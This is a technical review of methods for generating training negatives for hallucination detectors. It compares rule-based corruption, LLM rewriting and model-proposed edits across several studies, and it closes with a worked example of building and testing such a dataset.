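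On BEGIN, a set of replies from older dialogue systems that detectors sort into supported, unsupported and generic, GPT-4 rewriting's advantage over the best rule-based method almost disappeared. Detectors trained with GPT-4 rewriting reached a macro-F1 of 0.473. The rule-based method, which changes names, subjects, objects or verbs in the source facts and then has a small model write a reply from the altered facts, reached 0.459. A third method, which supplies irrelevant evidence or none, reached 0.378. Zhang and colleagues took the scores of the two older methods from an earlier paper, so the training may have differed in other ways.

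Their rewrites cost $0.006 to $0.008 each, compared with $0.20 for a human label on one reply.

### Which created errors are harder?

*BioNLI* (Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian, 2022) combines rule-made and model-written negatives in one dataset. It uses biomedical abstracts that end with a conclusion about how one substance regulates another. The conclusion is the gold answer, and the earlier sentences are the context. Every test negative is synthetic, so the results measure difficulty but don't measure transfer to real errors.

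Seven rules corrupt the conclusion. Two other methods use a small language model that writes conclusions from abstracts. One keeps the conclusions that get the relation between the two substances wrong, and the other forces the model to use wrong substances or roles as it writes. Neither method rewrites a gold answer, as a prompted LLM would. Two biomedical graduate students inspected 50 of the model-written negatives and confirmed that 86% were unsupported.

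The table gives the share of negatives that the detector flagged. The detector is based on BioLinkBERT, a text encoder for biomedical papers. The last two columns compare a version that read only the conclusion with one that also read the context.

| Negative | Training examples | Test examples | Conclusion only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two names | 2,064 | 2,000 | 91% | 97% |
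| Exchange the two positions | 2,022 | 2,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Swap in an outside name | 1,466 | 1,524 | 64% | 99% |
| Negate a verb | 837 | 810 | 82% | 86% |
| Swap a number | 615 | 314 | 54% | 81% |
| Reverse a term, such as "increase" | 711 | 340 | 48% | 59% |
| Swap in a name from the context | 81 | 15 | 33% | 50% |
| Model output with forced errors | 547 | 102 | 53% | 56% |
| Model output with a wrong relation | 165 | 21 | 33% | 57% |

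Bastan and colleagues conclude that model-written negatives are harder on average, but difficulty varies more among the individual rules than between the two kinds of negative. The detector found 99% of swaps that used names from outside the context but only half of those that used names from within it, as expected from the argument for in-source swaps. Reversed terms were about as hard as the model-written negatives. The two exchange rules were easy because markers in the text show which substance regulates the other, so the detector could usually recognize the exchange without the context.

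Some of these figures are uncertain. The in-source swaps have only 15 test examples, and the hardest types were also rare in training. When Bastan and colleagues trained on a more even mix, the detector found 68% of both kinds of model-written negative but only 49% of reversed terms, so rarity explains only part of the difficulty. About one in seven model-written negatives may also be supported, in which case the detector is right to pass them.

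### Authentic errors in 2026

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM, Qwen3-32B, to insert unsupported claims into human-written peer reviews of conference papers, following a detailed list of error types. Lin and colleagues trained the same model as a detector on reviews from one conference and tested it on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another. Two experts who had not seen any detector's output read these reviews and found that 20 contained a hallucination.

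| Detector | Errors found | Correct reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

The trained detector found all 20 errors, while the untrained model missed one. With so few errors, the trained detector's long-run detection rate could still be about 85%. The clearer benefit of training was fewer false alarms, which fell from 337 to 252. Real errors are so rare that only 20 of the 272 reviews the trained detector flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20 reviews, 17 of which contained errors.

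Synthetic tests had suggested fewer false alarms. On altered and unaltered reviews from the same second conference, the trained detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 13% of the unaltered ones. Lin and colleagues had selected those reviews for agreement with the final assessment of the paper, so the reviews probably contained fewer errors than ordinary ones. In a separate check, the researchers inspected 200 passages that a trained detector had flagged in real reviews and confirmed only 11 as hallucinations. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had quoted exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing.

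HalluPeer shows that a detector trained on LLM-inserted errors can find real ones. It doesn't include a detector trained on rule-made errors, so it can't show that LLM rewriting works better.

In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report high scores that may have less to do with errors. They had LLMs alter news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh, then trained detectors to separate the altered articles from the originals. The detectors judged the text alone, without a source. On 290 false news items from a fact-checking organization, matched with truthful articles, the detectors reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 to 0.88.

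People had written all the original articles in the training data, and an LLM had written all the altered ones. To see whether the detectors had learned to recognize machine-written text, Aristombayeva and colleagues tested them on false Russian items written by people. They found signals related to truthfulness as well as signals of machine style, which varied between models.

The score on real misinformation could also come from differences in style, because the false items had circulated as claims or articles of many kinds, while the truthful ones came from established news sites. Another difference is that 225 of the 290 false items in the Kazakh test were machine-translated from Russian, while the truthful articles were originally written in Kazakh.

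### The same edit, but harder

Goyal and Durrett's results suggest choosing rules that imitate real error types, but Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* that this may not be enough. They sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei printed by type of error, then wrote word-replacement rules for the common types, including wrong names, antonyms, numbers, dates and units. They also selected 147 of the real errors that a single word replacement could fix.

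GPT-5.4 was given six examples and asked to mark the errors in both sets. Its word-level F1 was 52.0% on the rule-made errors and 16.9% on the real ones. For finding the right sentence, it scored 43.8% on the rule-made errors and 10.6% on the real ones.

Both sets contain errors that a single replacement can produce, so broad differences in form can't explain the whole gap. It probably also matters which word is wrong and how plausible the wrong version sounds. A random replacement often clashes with the rest of the article, and GPT-5.4 did best on rule-made errors that the surrounding text revealed. Reporters' mistakes have already passed an editor, so few of them are obvious.

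This study is only indirect evidence about hallucination detectors. GPT-5.4 had no source document, so it had to rely on its own knowledge and the rest of the article, and it was prompted rather than trained. Iwamoto and colleagues trained two smaller models on rule-made errors, which raised one model's word-level F1 on the rule-made test from 10.9% to 36.2%, but they did not test either model on the real corrections.

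People and LLMs also make different kinds of mistakes. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 620 wrong answers from two hallucination datasets and found only one that involved a misconverted Japanese character, a wrong order of magnitude or a wrong unit. Those types made up 49 of Nikkei's 234 corrections. Developers who base their rules on human errors would therefore spend effort on mistakes that LLMs rarely make.

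### Confounds, and how little of this compares rules with rewriting

The scores in these studies can't be ranked together because the studies use different metrics (balanced accuracy, AUROC, macro-F1 and recall) on tasks ranging from news summaries to peer reviews. Belikova and Rykov hold that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. In their view, scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are sufficiently alike in their definition of an error, unit of judgement, mix of examples and metric.

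The base model can change the result too. Adding ANLI made FactCC's data competitive on XSum with T5-11B but not with T5-base. Researchers who test only a small detector might therefore reject a training set that would work for a larger one. Label noise is another confound, since relabelling Falsesum's examples mattered about as much as replacing the summaries.

Detector performance also varies with the age of the text. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompted GPT-3.5 detector on four datasets of model output. Its F1 was 0.780 on a dataset from 2020, 0.694 on one from 2021, 0.576 on one from early 2023 and 0.130 on one from late 2023 that included GPT-4's output. Some of this decline occurs because F1 falls when errors become rarer, and the datasets also differ in other ways. Still, rules that catch the mistakes of a 2019 summarizer may catch few of those made by a current LLM.

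Only three of these studies trained detectors on both rule-made and model-written negatives and then tested them on errors that had not been planted. Goyal and Durrett generated their model-written negatives with a paraphrasing model, and Gekhman and colleagues used small gap-filling models, so neither study used a prompted LLM for this. Of the two gap-filling methods, only Falsesum produced a better detector than FactCC's rules on CNN/Daily Mail. On XSum, both produced worse detectors than the rules once all three training sets included ANLI. In the third study, by Zhang and colleagues, LLM rewriting worked better than entity changes, but the test had 312 replies and the best method also used different supported examples. None of the three studies tested answers to questions about retrieved passages. The PARALLAX probe was tested on RAGTruth, but with too few examples to support a conclusion.

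None of these studies ran a fair test of the two kinds of negatives. A fair test would corrupt the same gold answers once by rule and once with a current LLM, check both sets of labels the same way, train the same base model on equal numbers of each kind, and test on natural hallucinations from recent models.

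## Combining rules with a language model

Builders can combine the two methods by using a language model to choose the error and a program to make the change. This keeps some of the variety of LLM-rewritten negatives and most of the control of programmatic ones.

### Proposing an edit and applying it

The model reads the context, the question and the gold answer, but it doesn't write a new answer. It returns only the words to replace and their replacement, as in this invented reply about the Harlow Bridge:

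```
{
  "original": "412 metres long",
  "replacement": "412 metres long, including the approach roads"
}
```

A program does the rest:

1. Confirm that the original words occur exactly once in the gold answer.
2. Reject the edit if it changes nothing, changes too much of the answer or contains a giveaway such as "incorrectly".
3. Make the replacement.
4. Record the position of the new words as the span label.

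The result is "Ada Renn designed it, and it is 412 metres long, including the approach roads." Word-swapping rules can't produce this kind of baseless addition, and the rest of the answer is unchanged. In step 4, the program should first trim the words that the original and the replacement share. Otherwise the span would include "412 metres long", which the context supports.

Leaving the rest of the answer unchanged matters because detectors can learn to flag an LLM's style. Aristombayeva and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. One of their detectors flagged 35.2% of the original articles but all of the rewrites. Another flagged 58.6% of the rewrites. Small edits leave much less of the model's style in the text, but the model still writes the inserted words, so the shortcut audit remains necessary.

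A proposed edit can also be unsuitable for the answer or leave its meaning unchanged. Lin and colleagues, whose model edits whole sentences of peer reviews, screen for both problems. Before editing, a model checks whether the error type suits the sentence. For example, a number error needs a sentence that contains a number. After editing, a model compares the two versions and the pipeline discards any edit that didn't change the meaning, but the label checks are still needed.

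### The 2026 LettuceDetect data

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) used proposed edits to build 74,285 training examples for a new version of LettuceDetect. The examples came from five sources, and half contained errors.

| Source | Examples | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 18,524 | 9,268 |
| Output of developer tools | 11,365 | 5,682 |
| Research papers | 5,355 | 2,677 |
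| README files | 13,803 | 6,900 |
| Wikipedia | 25,238 | 12,618 |

The code examples come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues and the patches that fixed them. The gold answer is the developers' fix, and the context contains the relevant files as they were before the fix. Gemma 4 31B proposes the errors for these examples. For the other sources, Qwen 3.6 35B proposes the errors, first writing a gold answer if there isn't one.

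The general prompt instructs the model to make one or two edits, each as small as possible, that together change less than 30% of the answer. In one code example, the model changes a function name to produce `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, and the program marks only `set_active_device` as unsupported.

The program rejects an edit if:

- the original words are missing or occur more than once;
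- the replacement is the same as the original;
- the changed part covers too much of the answer;
- a supposedly invented name already occurs in the context;
- the new text contains a hint such as "incorrect".

Only about half of the attempted code edits pass. The rejected ones each use a model call but no human time, and some of them would have taught the detector to look for hint words.

The rule about invented names keeps the label correct but may create the same shortcut as swaps with outside names. It affects the 2,275 of 9,268 code examples with an error that contain an invented reference. Of the rest, 4,719 contain a contradiction and 2,274 an unsupported addition.

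Gold answers can also appear to contain invented calls, because a correct fix may call a function defined outside the selected files. To prevent this, Kovács and colleagues added the missing definitions from the same version of the software and looked up functions from outside libraries in a documentation index.

The code data does not pair the correct and corrupted versions of the same fix. Each corrupted fix is still very close to a supported one, but the dataset lacks the guarantee against shortcuts such as length that minimal pairs would give. No answer-only test is reported, so it is unclear whether this matters.

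The researchers reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set and kept 2,015. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, and they settled the flagged cases after a blind second judgement. They removed 23 examples and relabelled five as supported, so about 1.4% had a serious fault. They upheld 41 of 44 disputed errors. Span boundaries were less reliable, and the review tightened 235 of them in a test set with roughly 2,000 marked spans. The training data and the other test sources had only automatic checks, so their boundaries are probably no better.

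### What the new detector scored

Kovács and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, to list the unsupported spans. They trained it on the new data combined with RAGTruth and PsiloQA. The table gives span-level F1, measured by character overlap, for this detector and for a much larger model that they prompted but did not train.

| Test source | Origin of the errors | Test examples | New detector | gpt-oss-120b |
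|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Proposed edits | 2,015 | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | Proposed edits | 617 | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | Proposed edits | 440 | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| README files | Proposed edits | 641 | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | Proposed edits | 1,388 | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| PsiloQA | Semi-natural | 2,897 | 0.732 | not tested |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 2,700 | 0.574 | not tested |
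| All | | 10,698 | 0.689 | |

On code, the larger of the two original LettuceDetect models scored 0.17. The best LLM judge, a 550-billion-parameter model with a task-specific prompt, scored 0.22. The judges often flagged correct new code because it did not appear in the context, although a fix has to contain new code. According to the model card for LettuceDetect's *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, the judges' balanced accuracy on whole answers was about 50%. MiniCheck-7B flagged every answer and still had an F1 of 0.67.

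The gap on code is large, but the comparison favours the new detector. Five of the seven test sources were built in the same way as its training data, though from different repositories, papers and articles. Unlike the other systems, it had therefore been trained on the same kinds of planted error and had learned that new code can be supported.

RAGTruth is a better test of performance on real errors, and the new detector's span score is lowest there. On whole answers, the new detector reached an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 79.2% for the older detector and 83.9% for RAG-HAT, a specialized model with 8 billion parameters. Its span-level F1 of 57.4% is slightly below the older detector's 58.9%. The new detector's training data also included RAGTruth, and its base model is about five times as large as the older detector's. Without a version trained only on RAGTruth, we can't tell how the 74,285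 new examples affected performance on natural hallucinations.

### A tagger and a small model

In a simpler combination, a program also chooses what to change. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, used this approach to fix AlignScore, a detector that handled small changes in names and numbers badly. Given a text about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, AlignScore gave a claim about "Mari Louze" a support score of 0.965 out of 1. When the text gave a height of "2,000 ft", a claim with "2000 ft" scored only 0.021.

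Wang and colleagues used a named-entity tagger to find people, organizations, dates and quantities in supported claims. Mistral-7B, a small language model, supplied a substitute for each, and a program swapped it into the claim. For numbers, Mistral also wrote harmless variants, such as "one hundred" for "100", which the researchers labelled supported. This keeps a detector from treating every difference in format as an error. The researchers found that asking Mistral for the substitute alone gave better claims than asking it to rewrite the whole claim, but they give no figures.

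The table compares their detector with and without this extra data. All scores are AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Test | Without the substitutions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Altered names | 64.0 | 84.8 |
| Altered numbers | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| Average of three existing benchmarks | 86.0 | 86.4 |

The extra training largely fixed the weakness it targeted, at least on test examples made with the same prompts. The average score on existing benchmarks barely changed.

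The prompts may explain part of that. The prompt for names tells Mistral to change one or two letters, as in "Dee Smith" to "Dee Smyth" and "cricket" to "cracket". The results look more like spelling mistakes than LLM errors, since an LLM is more likely to name the wrong person than to misspell the right one. Some readers would also accept a misspelt name as supported. Anyone reusing the method could instead ask for a different person of the same profession and period, and forbid spelling variants. The prompt for numbers is closer to real errors. One of its examples changes "more than 10 years ago" to "within 10 years", which a rule that only alters digits could not do.

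### Choosing the difficulty

Someone building a training set who can make more negatives than they need has to choose which to keep. There is little evidence for selecting the hard ones, though they seem more valuable.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) measures an example's difficulty by its fool rate, the share of three LLM judges that accept a wrong line filled into a piece of code as correct. The judges are not told that the line may be wrong. Erfanian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples from each of three difficulty groups, then counted how often it filled a gap with exactly the right code.

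| Judges fooled | Exact matches after training |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| One | 37.4% |
| Two or three | 37.7% |

The untrained model scored 42.9%, and training on any of the three groups made it worse, so these results are not clear evidence of a benefit from avoiding the easiest examples. Training on a random sample of 5,000 examples gave 18.7%, below all three groups, which suggests that something other than difficulty also affected these small runs. With 16,589 examples per group, the differences shrank to less than one point.

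The experiment also trained a model to complete code, not to detect errors. The model learned only from the correct code, in places where a wrong line had fooled the judges. The fool rate is still a convenient way to sort negatives, but this result doesn't show that a detector should train on the hardest ones.

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) did train detectors in *Teaching with Lies*, starting with 17,000 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from HaluEval and MedHallu, a similar dataset of medical questions. They used MiniCheck to estimate the probability that the context supported each hallucinated answer. They dropped answers below 0.25 as too easy and sorted the rest from low to high, so that training moved from easy negatives to hard ones. They trained with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability a model gives to one response in a pair relative to the other.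 The table compares the F1 of these detectors with that of detectors trained on randomly selected negatives.

| Detector | MedHallu, random | MedHallu, easy to hard | HaluEval, random | HaluEval, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 52.8 | 66.4 | 44.6 | 61.1 |
| 3 billion parameters | 69.4 | 75.9 | 63.1 | 75.3 |

The gains for the smaller detector are misleading. Its accuracy after easy-to-hard training was 52.7% on MedHallu and 46.8% on HaluEval, about what guessing would achieve if the classes are equal in size. Its F1 may have risen only because it flagged more answers as hallucinated. The larger detector's gains are more credible because its accuracy was 78.2% on MedHallu and 76.7% on HaluEval, but Pandit and colleagues don't report accuracy for the random version.

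For the larger detector, dropping the easiest negatives raised the average F1 from 0.743 to 0.756, while dropping the hardest (those scoring above 0.75) lowered it to 0.714. The hardest negatives therefore seem worth keeping. They are also the most likely to be mislabelled, because answers that the context supports get high scores too. A builder should check their labels first, and should probably treat easy-to-hard ordering as an option to test.

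### A worked build from 10,000 gold answers

The counts in this example are illustrative except where the text names a source.

The builder splits the data by document before making any negatives. If the 10,000 gold answers come from 2,000 documents, the builder assigns 1,600 documents to training, 200 to development and 200 to testing. Every question, answer and corrupted version stays in the same split as its document, and two articles about the same bridge count as one document.

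Kovács and colleagues split their data by repository, paper or article, and Chen and colleagues split theirs by context. Ivanov and colleagues removed overlaps after building their dataset by deleting every training example that came from a dialogue in the test set. They lost many of their supported training examples this way, because the same dialogues had supplied both correct and corrupted answers.

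The builder first checks the gold answers and drops the faulty ones, then attempts about two negatives for each remaining answer. For example, if 500 of 10,000 answers are dropped, the builder attempts 18,000 corruptions on the other 9,500.

| Kind of negative | Attempts | No usable edit | Fails the label check | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swapped within the context, by rule | 4,000 | 1,600 | 200 | 2,200 |
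| Number or date changed, by rule | 3,000 | 1,200 | 100 | 1,700 |
| Supporting sentence deleted, by rule | 3,000 | 300 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Replacement proposed by a model | 4,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Added detail proposed by a model | 4,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Total | 18,000 | 6,100 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

Two of these failure rates have some support from published work. Gabriel and colleagues could not insert an entity error into 41% of one-sentence summaries, and Kovács and colleagues lost about half of their proposed code edits. The other rates are guesses, so a builder should run a few hundred attempts of each kind before setting the quotas. Many deletion examples fail the label check because the context often repeats the deleted fact.

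**Each negative needs a supported counterpart.** For a swapped name or number, this is the gold answer with the same context. For a deletion, it is the gold answer with an irrelevant sentence removed from the context. An added detail makes the negative longer than the gold answer, so the counterpart keeps the longer answer and adds support for the detail to the context, for example "The 412 metres include the approach roads." If one gold answer has two negatives, the second can be paired with a harmless variant of that answer, such as "four hundred and twelve metres". This produces 10,000 pairs of supported examples and negatives, about 8,000 of them for training. The shortcut audit comes next, while the rules and prompts are still easy to change.

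The builder collects a few hundred natural hallucinations from the model that the detector will check, using documents outside the training set. At Shen's hallucination rates, finding 300 means labelling between about 590 and 6,800 answers, depending on the model. The builder puts 150 of them in a tuning set with 150 supported answers, and the other 150 in a final test set with another 150 supported answers. No document appears in both sets.

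**Compare a few mixes.** Suppose that 90 of the 150 errors in the tuning set are baseless and 60 are contradicted. The training pool has 4,720 programmatic negatives and 3,280 that a model proposed. To keep the size equal, the builder trains one detector on each of these sets of 3,200 negatives and their counterparts:

- programmatic negatives only;
- model-proposed negatives only;
- half of each;
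- 60% baseless and 40% contradicted, drawn from both sources.

With 300 tuning answers, a balanced accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a lead of one or two points is no reason to prefer one mix over another. If dozens of mixes were tried, the best score would mostly reflect luck. Training each detector several times with different random seeds makes the comparison a little more reliable. The same tuning answers can also be used to choose the cut-off between supported and unsupported.

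If no mix is clearly best, the one that matches the natural errors is a sensible default, because Zhang and colleagues' dialogue detectors did better the closer their training errors were to the real ones. The pool contains 3,520 baseless negatives for training (1,920 additions and 1,600 deletions), so if they make up 60% of the mix, the full training set can have about 5,870 negatives. The builder trains on that set and runs the final test once.

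The errors that models make naturally can differ a lot from those that are easy to generate. Ivanov and colleagues collected 2,155 faulty answers from four small models that were reporting the output of software tools. According to their LLM judges, only 14.2% of these answers contradicted the output, while 32.7% left out something the user needed. Omissions aren't hallucinations in the sense used here. Contradictions make up about 21% of the other errors, so a training set of name and number swaps would not imitate most of them.

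### When rules are enough

Rules work well on their own when the likely error is a wrong value in a known place. Ivanov and colleagues' program treats a tool's output as a tree of fields and replaces some of the values with values from other outputs that have the same structure, so the new value always has the right type. One version changes fields independently, and another changes a whole branch, as if the tool had returned the wrong record. The same method works for tables. If a table has a row for each bridge, a program can swap two bridges' lengths without a language model.

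For numbers, the detector itself can sometimes be a rule. *LettucePrevent* (2026) describes a number check based on text patterns that runs while a model writes its answer. The check cut numerical hallucinations by more than 60% in every model tested. But a rule that only checks whether each number appears in the context would miss in-source errors.

Rules also work for names if the context contains several of the same type. In code, a program can replace an identifier with a real function name from another file. A carefully prompted model is better for inventing a believable name that exists nowhere. Erfanian and colleagues' first prompts produced names that began with "Fake" or "Bogus".

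Rules alone are not enough for long free-form answers, whose errors include unsupported explanations, exaggerations and conclusions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector handles only one wrong span, though real outputs often contain several, and that synthetic data can't capture the full range of natural errors. Proposed edits cover part of this range, and the program can apply two or three to the same answer.

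Separate small edits still won't produce a false story that runs through a whole paragraph. To cover such errors, a builder can add some full LLM rewrites, along with supported answers written by the same LLM. Labelling natural hallucinations is also most worthwhile for long answers.
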